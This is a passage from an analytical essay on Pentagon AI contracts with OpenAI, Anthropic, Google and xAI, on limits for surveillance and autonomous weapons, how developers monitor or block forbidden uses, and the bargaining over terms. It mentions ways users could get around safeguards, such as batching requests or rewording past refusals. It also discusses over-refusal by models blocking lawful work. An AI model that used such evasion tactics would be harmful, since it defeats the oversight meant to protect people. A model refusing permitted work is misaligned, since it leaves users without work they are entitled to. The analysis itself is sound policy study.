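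The directive mainly sets requirements for review and testing. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter use. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The testing requirements apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

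The directive also does not cover cyber weapons or unarmed systems, and it applies only to the Pentagon. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, notes that this leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

A Pentagon lawyer could argue that OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons prohibits almost nothing, because it applies only where some rule requires human control, and the directive requires appropriate human judgment instead. OpenAI could reply that judgment over the use of force counts as a kind of control, since the parties presumably meant the ban to have some effect. Even if OpenAI won that argument, the Pentagon would have wide discretion over how much control is appropriate.

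The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because a model that recommends a target to an officer is not acting independently. The contract likewise bars the model from making other high-stakes decisions only if the same authorities require a human to approve them.

The contract's sentence on testing is stronger. It requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, whether or not a rule requires human control. If a commander used an OpenAI model in an untested weapon, the company would have a fairly clear complaint.

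OpenAI also believes that cloud-only hosting rules out fully autonomous weapons, because its models will not run on the weapons themselves. The Decoder replies that a drone could receive its targeting decisions from a cloud model over a data link.

### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models would have to meet current standards even if the government later relaxed them. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of defining a contract's limits by reference to outside rules.

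The published text gives this claim limited support. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that only the reference to Directive 3000.09 includes a date, 25 January 2023. Even that date is inconclusive without the rest of the contract, which might incorporate the rules "as in effect on" a certain day or follow them as they change.

The date also appears only in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. So even if the contract freezes the directive's testing requirements, it may not freeze whatever the directive requires about human control.

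The surveillance authorities are less likely to be fixed at one version. The contract mentions FISA "of 1978" because that is the statute's name. Congress has amended FISA many times since, and the parties almost certainly did not mean the original version. "Applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" more naturally refer to whatever rules apply when someone uses the model, though an unpublished clause could say otherwise.

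Trump's June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to express concern about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would manage the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

Suppose a revised directive let a commander deploy a semi-autonomous drone after a week of simulated trials. If the contract keeps the 2023 version of the directive, OpenAI could object that its model had not been through realistic testing. If the contract follows the current version, OpenAI would have to rely on the word "rigorous" in the contract itself, and the Pentagon would reply that the new directive explains what that word means.

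Freezing the 2023 directive would also preserve its exceptions. For example, the Deputy Secretary could still waive senior review in an emergency, though the waiver does not cover the separate testing requirements.

### What a restated legal duty adds

A contract term that repeats the law can still be useful. Suppose an agency uses an OpenAI model to transcribe illegally intercepted calls between Americans. The interception would be illegal even without the contract. OpenAI generally could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights, but Tillipman explains that it could claim a breach of its own agreement. OpenAI also says it could terminate the contract.

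The term might also help OpenAI before a dispute reaches court. According to thezvi, both sides believed that a company bound by an "all lawful use" clause could not design its safeguards to refuse legal requests unless the contract specifically excluded those requests. A clause that repeats the law would give OpenAI a contractual reason to block illegal requests, but not legal ones that it considers wrong.

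The contract gives the callers no new rights and makes no additional conduct illegal. If the agency's lawyers conclude that the interception is legal, OpenAI has to dispute their reading of surveillance law, possibly without access to the classified facts. With a fixed prohibition, OpenAI would only have to show that the agency had done what the contract forbids.

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, has questioned whether this difference matters. According to The Decoder, she argues that people can't distrust the government's reading of laws and contracts while believing that Anthropic's restrictions would have held. She is right that a government willing to break its promises could break either kind. But many disputes involve officials who are trying to comply and choose the reading most convenient for their mission, and a clear prohibition leaves them fewer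 such readings.

A fixed prohibition can also be vague. Amodei's statement did not set a number at which surveillance becomes "mass", and agency lawyers could dispute the threshold as easily as the meaning of FISA.

### The Google and xAI terms

Contract documents reveal little about what Google and xAI agreed to. The Intercept found that the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all mentioned refining models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of a 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement.

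None of the released Google or xAI documents has such a section. This is only weak evidence that the two companies' terms are looser, because the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for their work on classified networks. It may also have released some papers by mistake. In two of them, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals, but both said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

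On 28 April 2026, Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the Pentagon could use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* attributes details of the terms to an anonymous source and notes that the full contract is classified.

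The reported contract provides that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers who want to impose a duty usually write "shall not", as OpenAI's contract does, so "should not" could be only a recommendation.

It is also unclear whether the human oversight wording applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, mass surveillance of Americans might be acceptable with proper supervision by an official. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a Google spokesperson using the same ambiguous construction.

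The reported terms give Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions and require it to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Google therefore has very little power to enforce the restrictions, though it can still decline particular work. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition for drone swarm technology in February after an internal ethics review.

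Outsiders know even less about xAI's terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he assumed xAI would effectively promise the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". This was a competitor's guess and isn't reliable evidence of what xAI signed.

### A month of purchased location data

The analyst from the earlier examples again wants to trace several thousand Americans, this time through a month of purchased phone records. Her agency's lawyers consider this legal. She works for a military command, so OpenAI's exclusion of agencies like the NSA probably doesn't affect her.

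Anthropic's requested exception would very likely forbid the project, even though the data are legal to buy. The agency could argue that surveilling several thousand people is not "mass" surveillance, but the project is almost exactly what Amodei was worried about.

OpenAI's 28 February terms would probably allow the project. If the lawyers are right about the law and the analyst has a foreign intelligence purpose, the project complies with the legal authorities the terms name. OpenAI could call it "unconstrained monitoring", but the agency could cite whatever internal rules the analyst followed as constraints.

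The 2 March amendment changes the answer because following phones for a month is deliberate tracking, even under Carson's narrow definition, and the data are commercially acquired. The only serious defence is that the phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" makes the whole ban conditional. The amendment also omits the word "mass", so it should protect a single American an analyst deliberately tracks. In this respect, it goes further than the exception Anthropic wanted.

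The analyst might instead ask which phones were near a particular mosque on one afternoon. Carson's imaginary lawyer would say that a single search neither tracks nor monitors anyone. OpenAI could reply that the search is still surveillance in the ordinary sense, and the result would depend on whether a court preferred the ordinary or the technical meaning. Under Anthropic's exception, the main question would be whether one search of one place was large enough to count as mass surveillance.

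Under Google's reported terms, the month-long project seems to be something the Pentagon "should not" do. But the agency could argue that "should not" is only advice, or that a supervisor's approval is appropriate oversight.

### Forty targets and one approval

Suppose a cloud model analyses drone footage and marks 40 vehicles as enemy rocket launchers. An officer reviews the list for ten minutes, or 15 seconds per vehicle, and approves all 40 targets with a single click. Armed drones then attack those vehicles and nothing else.

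Under Directive 3000.09, this is probably a semi-autonomous system, because an operator has selected the individual targets. The directive explicitly allows such a system to identify potential targets and suggest them to an operator. The directive requires training and a clear interface, but sets no minimum time for the operator to consider each target. Such a system needs testing but not senior review.

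The answer changes if the officer approves "all rocket launchers of this model in the valley" and the drones find them. The directive treats a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, but not a general type of tank. The drones would now be choosing their own targets, so the weapon is autonomous and normally needs approval from the three senior officials, who could grant it.

Anthropic's exception, as Amodei described it, would not cover the list of 40 vehicles, because the officer is not "entirely" out of the loop. She might still miss an error in 15 seconds, which is a good reason to worry about an unreliable model. Anthropic would have a much stronger objection to the search of the valley, where the drones both select and engage targets. The Pentagon might answer that the officer remained in the loop because she chose the area and the type of vehicle.

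OpenAI's contract would also allow the attack on the 40 vehicles if the Pentagon had tested the system properly. It might allow the search of the valley too. Once the senior officials had approved the weapon, the Pentagon could argue that no policy required any further human control. The 2 March amendment doesn't change this because it only concerns surveillance.

Google's reported terms mention target selection, so they might apply even to the model's list of 40 vehicles. But they cover only target selection without "appropriate" human oversight. If the Pentagon decided that 15 seconds of oversight per vehicle was appropriate, and the attack was otherwise lawful, Google would have no right to veto it.

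## How a company can detect or block a forbidden use

When an officer approves 40 targets in ten minutes, an AI company can object only if it finds out. On many military systems, the company cannot see what users ask its model, so it depends on leaks, what its partners tell it, or safeguards built in beforehand.

### When a limit deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a rule partly by comparing what they would gain with what they expect to lose. Applied to a usage policy, a limit deters a forbidden use when

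*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the gain from the forbidden use.

Suppose a marketing firm uses an ordinary cloud service and could earn $10,000 by tracking people without their consent. The AI company has a 30 percent chance of noticing, and would then close the firm's account, which would cost the firm $200,000 in disrupted work. The expected cost is $60,000, so the limit deters the firm. Even a 6 percent chance of detection would deter it, because the expected cost would still be $12,000.

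Now suppose an agency on a classified network values the same kind of tracking at $1 million. Getting caught would cost it $5 million in legal claims, congressional hearings and the search for another supplier. But the AI company can't see the prompts and has only a 1 percent chance of hearing about the tracking from a whistleblower. The expected cost is $50,000, a twentieth of the gain. Deterring the agency would require a chance of detection above 20 percent or a cost of being caught above $100 million. Contract damages are very unlikely to raise the cost that much.

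A safeguard that blocks requests also helps by reducing the gain. If it blocks a share *b* of the forbidden work, the condition becomes *p* × *C* > (1 − *b*) × *G*. Blocking 90 percent of the agency's tracking would cut its gain to $100,000, so a detection chance just above 2 percent would be enough. With a 1 percent chance of detection, the safeguard would have to block more than 95 percent of the tracking.

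These figures are invented, and the real chance of detection depends heavily on the project's size. A program that employs hundreds of people is more likely to leak than one analyst's search, though the leak may take years. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001, and Edward Snowden's disclosures confirmed the details in 2013.

The condition also assumes that officials know they are breaking the limit. The risk of detection will not deter officials who sincerely read the contract differently. Monitoring is still useful then because it reveals the disagreement before the project has run for years.

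### From the company's own servers to a drone

A company has the most control when customers use its own service, because their prompts pass through its computers. It can store and scan the prompts, refuse to answer, and close accounts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect some harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. A company may still give up some of its ability to monitor use to win business, since some corporate customers insist that it keep no record of their prompts.

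A company can't always tell from a prompt what the user is trying to do. An analyst could upload a file of device numbers and ask which devices are at the same address overnight. Nothing in her request would show whether the owners are Americans or whether they agreed to be tracked. She could also divide several thousand phones into batches of 50, so that no single request looks like mass surveillance. The company would have to keep logs and compare her requests over time to notice the pattern.

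In a government cloud, what the company can see depends on who runs the computers and holds the logs. Anthropic's *Responsible AI that meets government needs* advertises access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds at up to Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. If the cloud provider holds the logs, Anthropic may see only what the provider and the agency agree to share. The customer can also switch the model off more easily than the company can. On 27 February 2026, GSA told agencies that its USAi platform would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. A supplier under GSA's standard clauses, however, has to keep providing the service during a dispute.

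A developer may be unable to see how its model is used on a classified cloud. In April 2026, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch" for Claude on Pentagon systems, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had argued the opposite, with Emil Michael writing in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government's lawyers later stopped defending this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But each new version must first pass tests that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises, using prompts that imitate real work.

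Training is therefore the main safeguard that still works after a developer hands over a model. A model trained to refuse certain surveillance requests may keep refusing them on a network its developer can't reach. But the developer receives no reports from it, and users may find wording that gets around the refusal. The developer can fix either problem only by supplying a new version, which the customer may decline to install.

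An integrator's platform puts another company between the developer and the user. The integrator may know who logs in, which data they can open and what they ask. A developer could negotiate a right to regular reports or audits, but the integrator can't pass on classified details to people without the necessary clearance. The integrator also has a commercial reason to side with the government, which is usually the larger customer.

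A forbidden use is hardest to detect or block on a device in the field, such as a drone. The device may have to work without a connection because an enemy is jamming its signals, so the developer can't monitor it or switch it off, and any log may be lost in a crash. A small drone can't carry enough computing power to run the largest models, but it can run smaller ones. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 about fully autonomous drones that run machine learning software on Nvidia chips. That software may not be a language model, but a language model on a drone would be just as hard to control.

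### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI claims that its cloud hosting, classifiers and cleared staff help give its Pentagon agreement more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's.

Cloud hosting is weaker evidence of oversight than OpenAI suggests, since Claude Gov also runs in a cloud and Anthropic can see nothing there. Oversight depends on who operates the safeguards and who can read the results. If a classifier flags a prompt and a cleared OpenAI employee can examine it, OpenAI can detect forbidden uses in a way that Anthropic cannot. If only the Pentagon sees the flag, the two companies are in much the same position. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" compliance, which suggests that its staff can see something, but the contract passages it published contain no right to inspect prompts or logs.

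A more convincing advantage is that OpenAI could adjust a classifier without retraining the whole model if analysts discovered a phrase that got around a safeguard. The Pentagon might still want to test the change first.

OpenAI's contract makes the classifiers' task harder because many of its limits depend on the law. A request to transcribe an intercepted call looks the same to a classifier whether or not a court approved the interception, unless someone supplies that information. The ban on deliberately tracking Americans is somewhat easier to apply, but it still requires information about whose phones are in the file.

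Volume is also a problem. Suppose military users send 10 million prompts a week, of which 100 are forbidden, and a classifier catches 95 of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand permitted prompts. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 95 real violations. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 840 hours, or the full working week of 21 people with security clearances. OpenAI could reduce the workload by flagging fewer prompts, but would then probably miss more violations.

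OpenAI's cleared staff may notice forbidden uses that a classifier misses. The February 2026 amendment that The Intercept obtained allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the military's combatant commands. But their job under that clause is to help government employees install and use the system, not to audit what those employees do. An engineer who saw a forbidden use might also be unable to describe it to OpenAI lawyers who lacked clearance. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be involved, but it doesn't explain what they can examine or stop.

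The amendment's blacked-out "System Oversight" section might answer some of these questions. It could give OpenAI a right to monitor use or describe how the Pentagon supervises itself. The Google and xAI papers released so far have no such section, but they don't cover classified networks, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated better oversight.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

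A safeguard strong enough to stop forbidden uses will sometimes stop permitted ones. For example, if an officer asks an OpenAI model whether a convoy is carrying civilians, a classifier might block the question because it misclassifies it as a request to choose targets. OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack.

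OpenAI could argue that permission to use a system does not guarantee that the system will answer every question. The permission also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might include the classifier. The Pentagon could reply that its permission would mean little if OpenAI could withdraw it for individual prompts. It could add that the phrase "full discretion" comes from OpenAI's announcement, not from the published contract language. Based on the published language alone, OpenAI probably has the better argument, although an unpublished clause could easily change that.

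In January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks it is reasonable to read this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. She also quotes Altman telling employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept them "even if our safety stack annoys them". If the government accepts the safeguards for that reason, OpenAI's protection depends on its models staying better than competing models that refuse less. An officer with several companies' models on the same network could switch to another when one refuses.

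Anthropic reportedly suggested handling exceptions case by case. Michael said that the company's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's two restrictions. He later described this as demanding an approval role in military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably dislike having to call a supplier during a battle.

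A less intrusive option would be to let the officer override the block and record her reasons for later review by cleared staff. The company would give up some of its power to prevent a forbidden use but would be more likely to detect it. This might work well for surveillance, where a project can last for months, but would be much less satisfactory for a missile strike.

Building effective safeguards may also carry a legal risk. In September 2026, the appeals court in Washington adopted a broad definition of a supply chain risk. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a technology industry association's critical account of the ruling, quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which warned that the definition would cover a contractor "willing and able" to enforce restrictions on how its product works if the Pentagon considered them unreasonable. If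 she is right, a company with a working safeguard could be more exposed than one with only a written promise.

### Models that refuse less

Developers also adapt their models to reduce refusals. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic had made Claude Gov models exclusively for the US government, for work such as intelligence analysis, threat assessment and strategic planning. These models can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The CDC's trouble with refusals shows why agencies want such changes. But when a developer removes a refusal that also blocked forbidden uses, it has to rely more on the contract to prevent them.

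OpenAI criticised other companies for reducing their models' guardrails and relying mainly on usage policies, and said it was not giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off". In September 2026, The Intercept published contract language that seemed to contradict that claim in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A document labelled "P00003" described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February, which indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to a version with the same label.

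OpenAI replied that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesman said that no active contract with OpenAI contained the phrase.

The government's handling of the document makes these denials harder to assess. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days after that, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised to provide the correct one later. A Pentagon official suggested that somebody had mixed up the files but could not explain how.

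OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the phrase. Whether OpenAI ever accepted it is still disputed, and the later contract doesn't resolve the dispute. The 27 February version has a section on "Mission Models" under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

What "minimal" would have required is also unclear. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks it probably meant few or no safeguards. A Pentagon lawyer could say it meant avoiding mistakes like the CDC refusals while keeping the refusals the contract required. The phrase includes no number and no list of requests the model should still refuse, so an engineer trying to comply would have had to guess.

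### What Anthropic knew about Maven

A developer may learn little about even a very prominent deployment of its model, as the use of Claude in Iran shows. *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that US Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which draws on Claude and other AI tools. The system generates targets, ranks them by strategic importance and helps match them with weapons. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April.

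On the first day, 28 February, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International reported that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the weapon was probably an American Tomahawk missile.

Speaking to Bloomberg in June about Claude's role, Amodei said, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He still thought the use had complied with Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he couldn't know whether a human had made that decision without knowing how the military had used the model.

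This objection is mostly right. Amodei may have relied on what he knew of the Pentagon's procedures, and people normally plan and launch Tomahawk strikes, so somebody quite likely approved this one. But to check what happened, rather than what should have happened under those procedures, Anthropic would need a record of what Claude recommended, who reviewed it and what else they looked at.

The number of strikes can't replace that record, because it doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which would suggest cursory review if one officer approved them all. Ten officers sharing the work would each have had about 14 minutes per target, and planners may have approved many targets before the war began. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created the original Project Maven, still worries that faster targeting leads to worse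 decisions. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked at a workshop at Stanford.

Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir built Maven, so it is probably better placed to know than Anthropic, but it also has an interest in avoiding blame. Its statement does not rule out that the software was involved. Maven could have recommended the school as a target without malfunctioning if a military database wrongly listed the school as a military building. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. By 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

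Better visibility might not have revealed a breach, because Anthropic's restriction applied to weapons that act without human control. But it would have helped Anthropic judge whether Claude was reliable enough for this work, and concern about reliability was its main reason for the restriction.

### A question about an operation

Anthropic seems to have asked about one military operation, the January 2026 raid in which American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Built In reports that news of Claude's use in the raid brought the company's conflict with the Pentagon to a head, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that officials cited the raid as a flashpoint.

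In a less dramatic account in the court record, Michael stated that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had talked to a software vendor that supports the Pentagon and questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not identify the operation or the vendor. They were presumably the Maduro raid and Palantir, since Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, but the court's findings do not confirm this.

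The record also doesn't show what the executive asked. The question might have been whether Claude could do the job, whether the operation was legal or whether it was moral. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and neither side disputes this. His public statement in February also said the company had never objected to particular military operations.

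Michael nevertheless cited the question as one reason for treating Anthropic as a security risk. This gives other developers a reason not to ask their integrators similar questions. When a developer has no logs from a network, asking may be its only way to find out how the military is using its model there. A developer that stops asking is even less likely to detect a forbidden use.

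## Bargaining between the Pentagon and the AI companies

Michael's complaint about that question came after about two years of good relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under restrictions that Anthropic wrote and gradually relaxed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with those restrictions in place, and did not regard the restrictions as a security risk. The dispute began when the Pentagon started writing the terms itself.

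### Four agreements and a new platform

The July 2025 awards were worth up to $200 million for each of the four companies, in Anthropic's case over two years. The files The Intercept obtained contain much of the same wording for all four. Each company agreed to comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join its officials in simulated scenarios, and in return could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

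The repeated wording suggests that the Pentagon drafted these provisions and the companies mostly accepted them. Anthropic wrote the policy that limited the use of Claude, and the firms that hosted Claude for the Pentagon had agreed to it. So each side had followed some of the other's terms. thezvi points out that Hegseth was already Secretary of Defense at the time.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, and told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction. The two sides met to negotiate on 4 December. Five days later Hegseth launched the platform with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Gemini could handle sensitive but unclassified material, so the Pentagon no longer needed Claude for ordinary office work, but Claude was still the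 only frontier model it had on classified networks.

### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a department-wide AI strategy memo addressed to senior leaders (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. He also wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons.

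Two other parts of the memo affected the Pentagon's bargaining power in opposite directions. Hegseth required modular systems, so that officials could replace one component without the main contractor's help. This makes any single model easier to drop. He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which strengthens whichever company has the best one.

The memo made "any lawful use" the Pentagon's own standard term, so, at least on paper, every AI company had to accept the Pentagon's terms or go without a contract. It also made exceptions harder for the Pentagon to grant, because if Anthropic kept its two restrictions, Google, OpenAI and xAI could ask for the same. This may partly explain why the Pentagon would not rule out uses it said it didn't want.

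### What each side argued

Michael set out the Pentagon's case most fully in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had announced Anthropic's punishment. He argued the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also thought giving a supplier a say over particular uses would create serious operational risk, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile company.

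The practical part of this argument is reasonable. A commander who plans around a model needs to know in advance that she can use it, and a supplier's lawyers could interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance" differently than her own lawyers do. But a more precise definition would also have reduced that uncertainty while keeping the restriction.

Amodei made his case in emails to Michael. He wrote on 15 January that his proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not reliable enough and offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make it more reliable. He wrote in his public statement that the Pentagon had not accepted this offer.

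Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly over rights, but also over reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. An agency could then break its own rules by accident, which should worry even officials who see nothing wrong with the surveillance they asked for.

Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. The offers weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, because a supplier can usually get better terms if the customer fears a disruptive exit. But they made Anthropic look more trustworthy, and they later became awkward for officials who claimed the company might sabotage its own model.

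### The ultimatum

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude.

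These demands were the closest the Pentagon came to offering Anthropic a contract of adhesion, in which one party sets the terms and the other can only accept or reject them. Amodei refused on 26 February, but PBS's *Anthropic 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* (2026) reported that the company was not walking away from the talks.

In private, both sides were apparently still making concessions. According to thezvi, whose account relies partly on unnamed sources, Anthropic offered to allow work under FISA as long as it did not have to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. The Pentagon was willing to remove most uses of the phrase "as appropriate" but insisted on the data analysis. If this account is correct, the last major disagreement was over the kind of legal surveillance that Amodei had used as his main example.

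Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. that Friday, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which went well beyond refusing to buy its products.

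The negotiations continued even after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close". The exchange ended on 4 March, the same day The Information published a leaked memo in which Amodei accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about their deal. The court record does not show whether the leak ended the talks.

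### When a company refuses

A company refuses the government's terms if accepting them would cost it more than it would lose by refusing:

*A* > *L* + *P*

Here *A* is the cost of accepting, *L* is the profit lost with the contract, and *P* is any penalty outside the contract. *A* includes the losses from staff resigning and customers leaving, plus the amount the company's leaders would pay to keep their model out of work they object to.

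Suppose accepting a customer's terms would cost a company $400 million and the contract would earn it $50 million. An ordinary customer can only take away the contract, so the company refuses. If the customer is a government that will certainly impose a $2 billion penalty for refusing, then refusing costs $2.05 billion and the company accepts.

In practice the company has to guess whether the government will carry out the threat and whether the courts will allow it. If the company puts the chance of the penalty at 10 percent, refusing has an expected cost of $250 million, so it still refuses. It accepts if it puts the chance above 17.5 percent.

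The threat also works only if accepting removes the danger. Suppose the company expects a 25 percent chance of the penalty if it refuses. If accepting would eliminate that risk, refusing costs $550 million, so the company accepts. But if accepting would still leave a 10 percent chance of the penalty, refusing adds only 15 percentage points to the risk and costs $350 million, so the company refuses. A government's threats are therefore less effective if it punishes suppliers unpredictably.

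For Anthropic, the contract's value is the best documented part of the condition. The contract was capped at $200 million over two years, so it would have brought in an average of at most $100 million a year in revenue, and less in profit.

The penalty could have been much larger. Anthropic told the court that it might lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the government's measures. Anthropic had an incentive to describe large losses, but even $2 billion would be 20 times a year's revenue under the contract.

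Nobody has published an estimate of what accepting would have cost Anthropic, but its refusal gives a rough indication. If Anthropic expected a 25 percent chance of losing $2 billion in revenue, and counted revenue as profit, it must have valued the two restrictions at more than $600 million. That figure is not absurd for a company that says it gave up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A company more confident of winning in court could have refused even if it valued the restrictions at much less.

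The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. The government had argued in the lawsuit that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If the judge was right, the penalty should have had no effect on Anthropic's choice. But Hegseth had presented the choice differently on 24 February, and Anthropic had to decide based on what he said.

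### The threat to compel supply

The Defense Production Act would have left Anthropic no lawful way to refuse. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders, and wilful disobedience is a crime. DW reported that officials saw it as a way to give the military broader authority over Anthropic's products.

A company has less reason to refuse the government's terms if it expects the government to force it to supply the model anyway. In the example, accepting the terms would cost the company $400 million. If there is a 50 percent chance that the government will compel the company after it refuses, refusing saves only $200 million on average. The saving may be somewhat higher, because employees and customers would probably blame a company less for supplying a model under a legal order than for agreeing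 to supply it.

It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could have removed Anthropic's restrictions. The government would have had a better case for demanding the existing version of Claude than for ordering Anthropic to train a new one with fewer safeguards. Regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term, and the Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had already changed the policy for the Pentagon several times.

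Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. This is a good legal argument, but it matters less in a negotiation, because the Pentagon had to carry out only one of its threats. The government chose the designation and did not invoke the Act.

### Why OpenAI signed

OpenAI began negotiating on Wednesday 25 February, the day after the ultimatum, and signed a deal that Friday evening. Altman later called it "definitely rushed" and said he had wanted to calm the dispute, but thezvi argues that it undermined Anthropic by giving the Pentagon another supplier. The Pentagon already had some alternatives. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, reported before the deadline that xAI had signed an agreement and Google was close to one.

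The Pentagon could negotiate with all these companies at once, while OpenAI believed that antitrust law prevented it from even discussing the terms with Anthropic. This put the companies in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies compete for work worth 100, and each values keeping its restrictions at 30:

| | The other refuses | The other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 80 | 30 |
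| Company signs | 100 | 50 |

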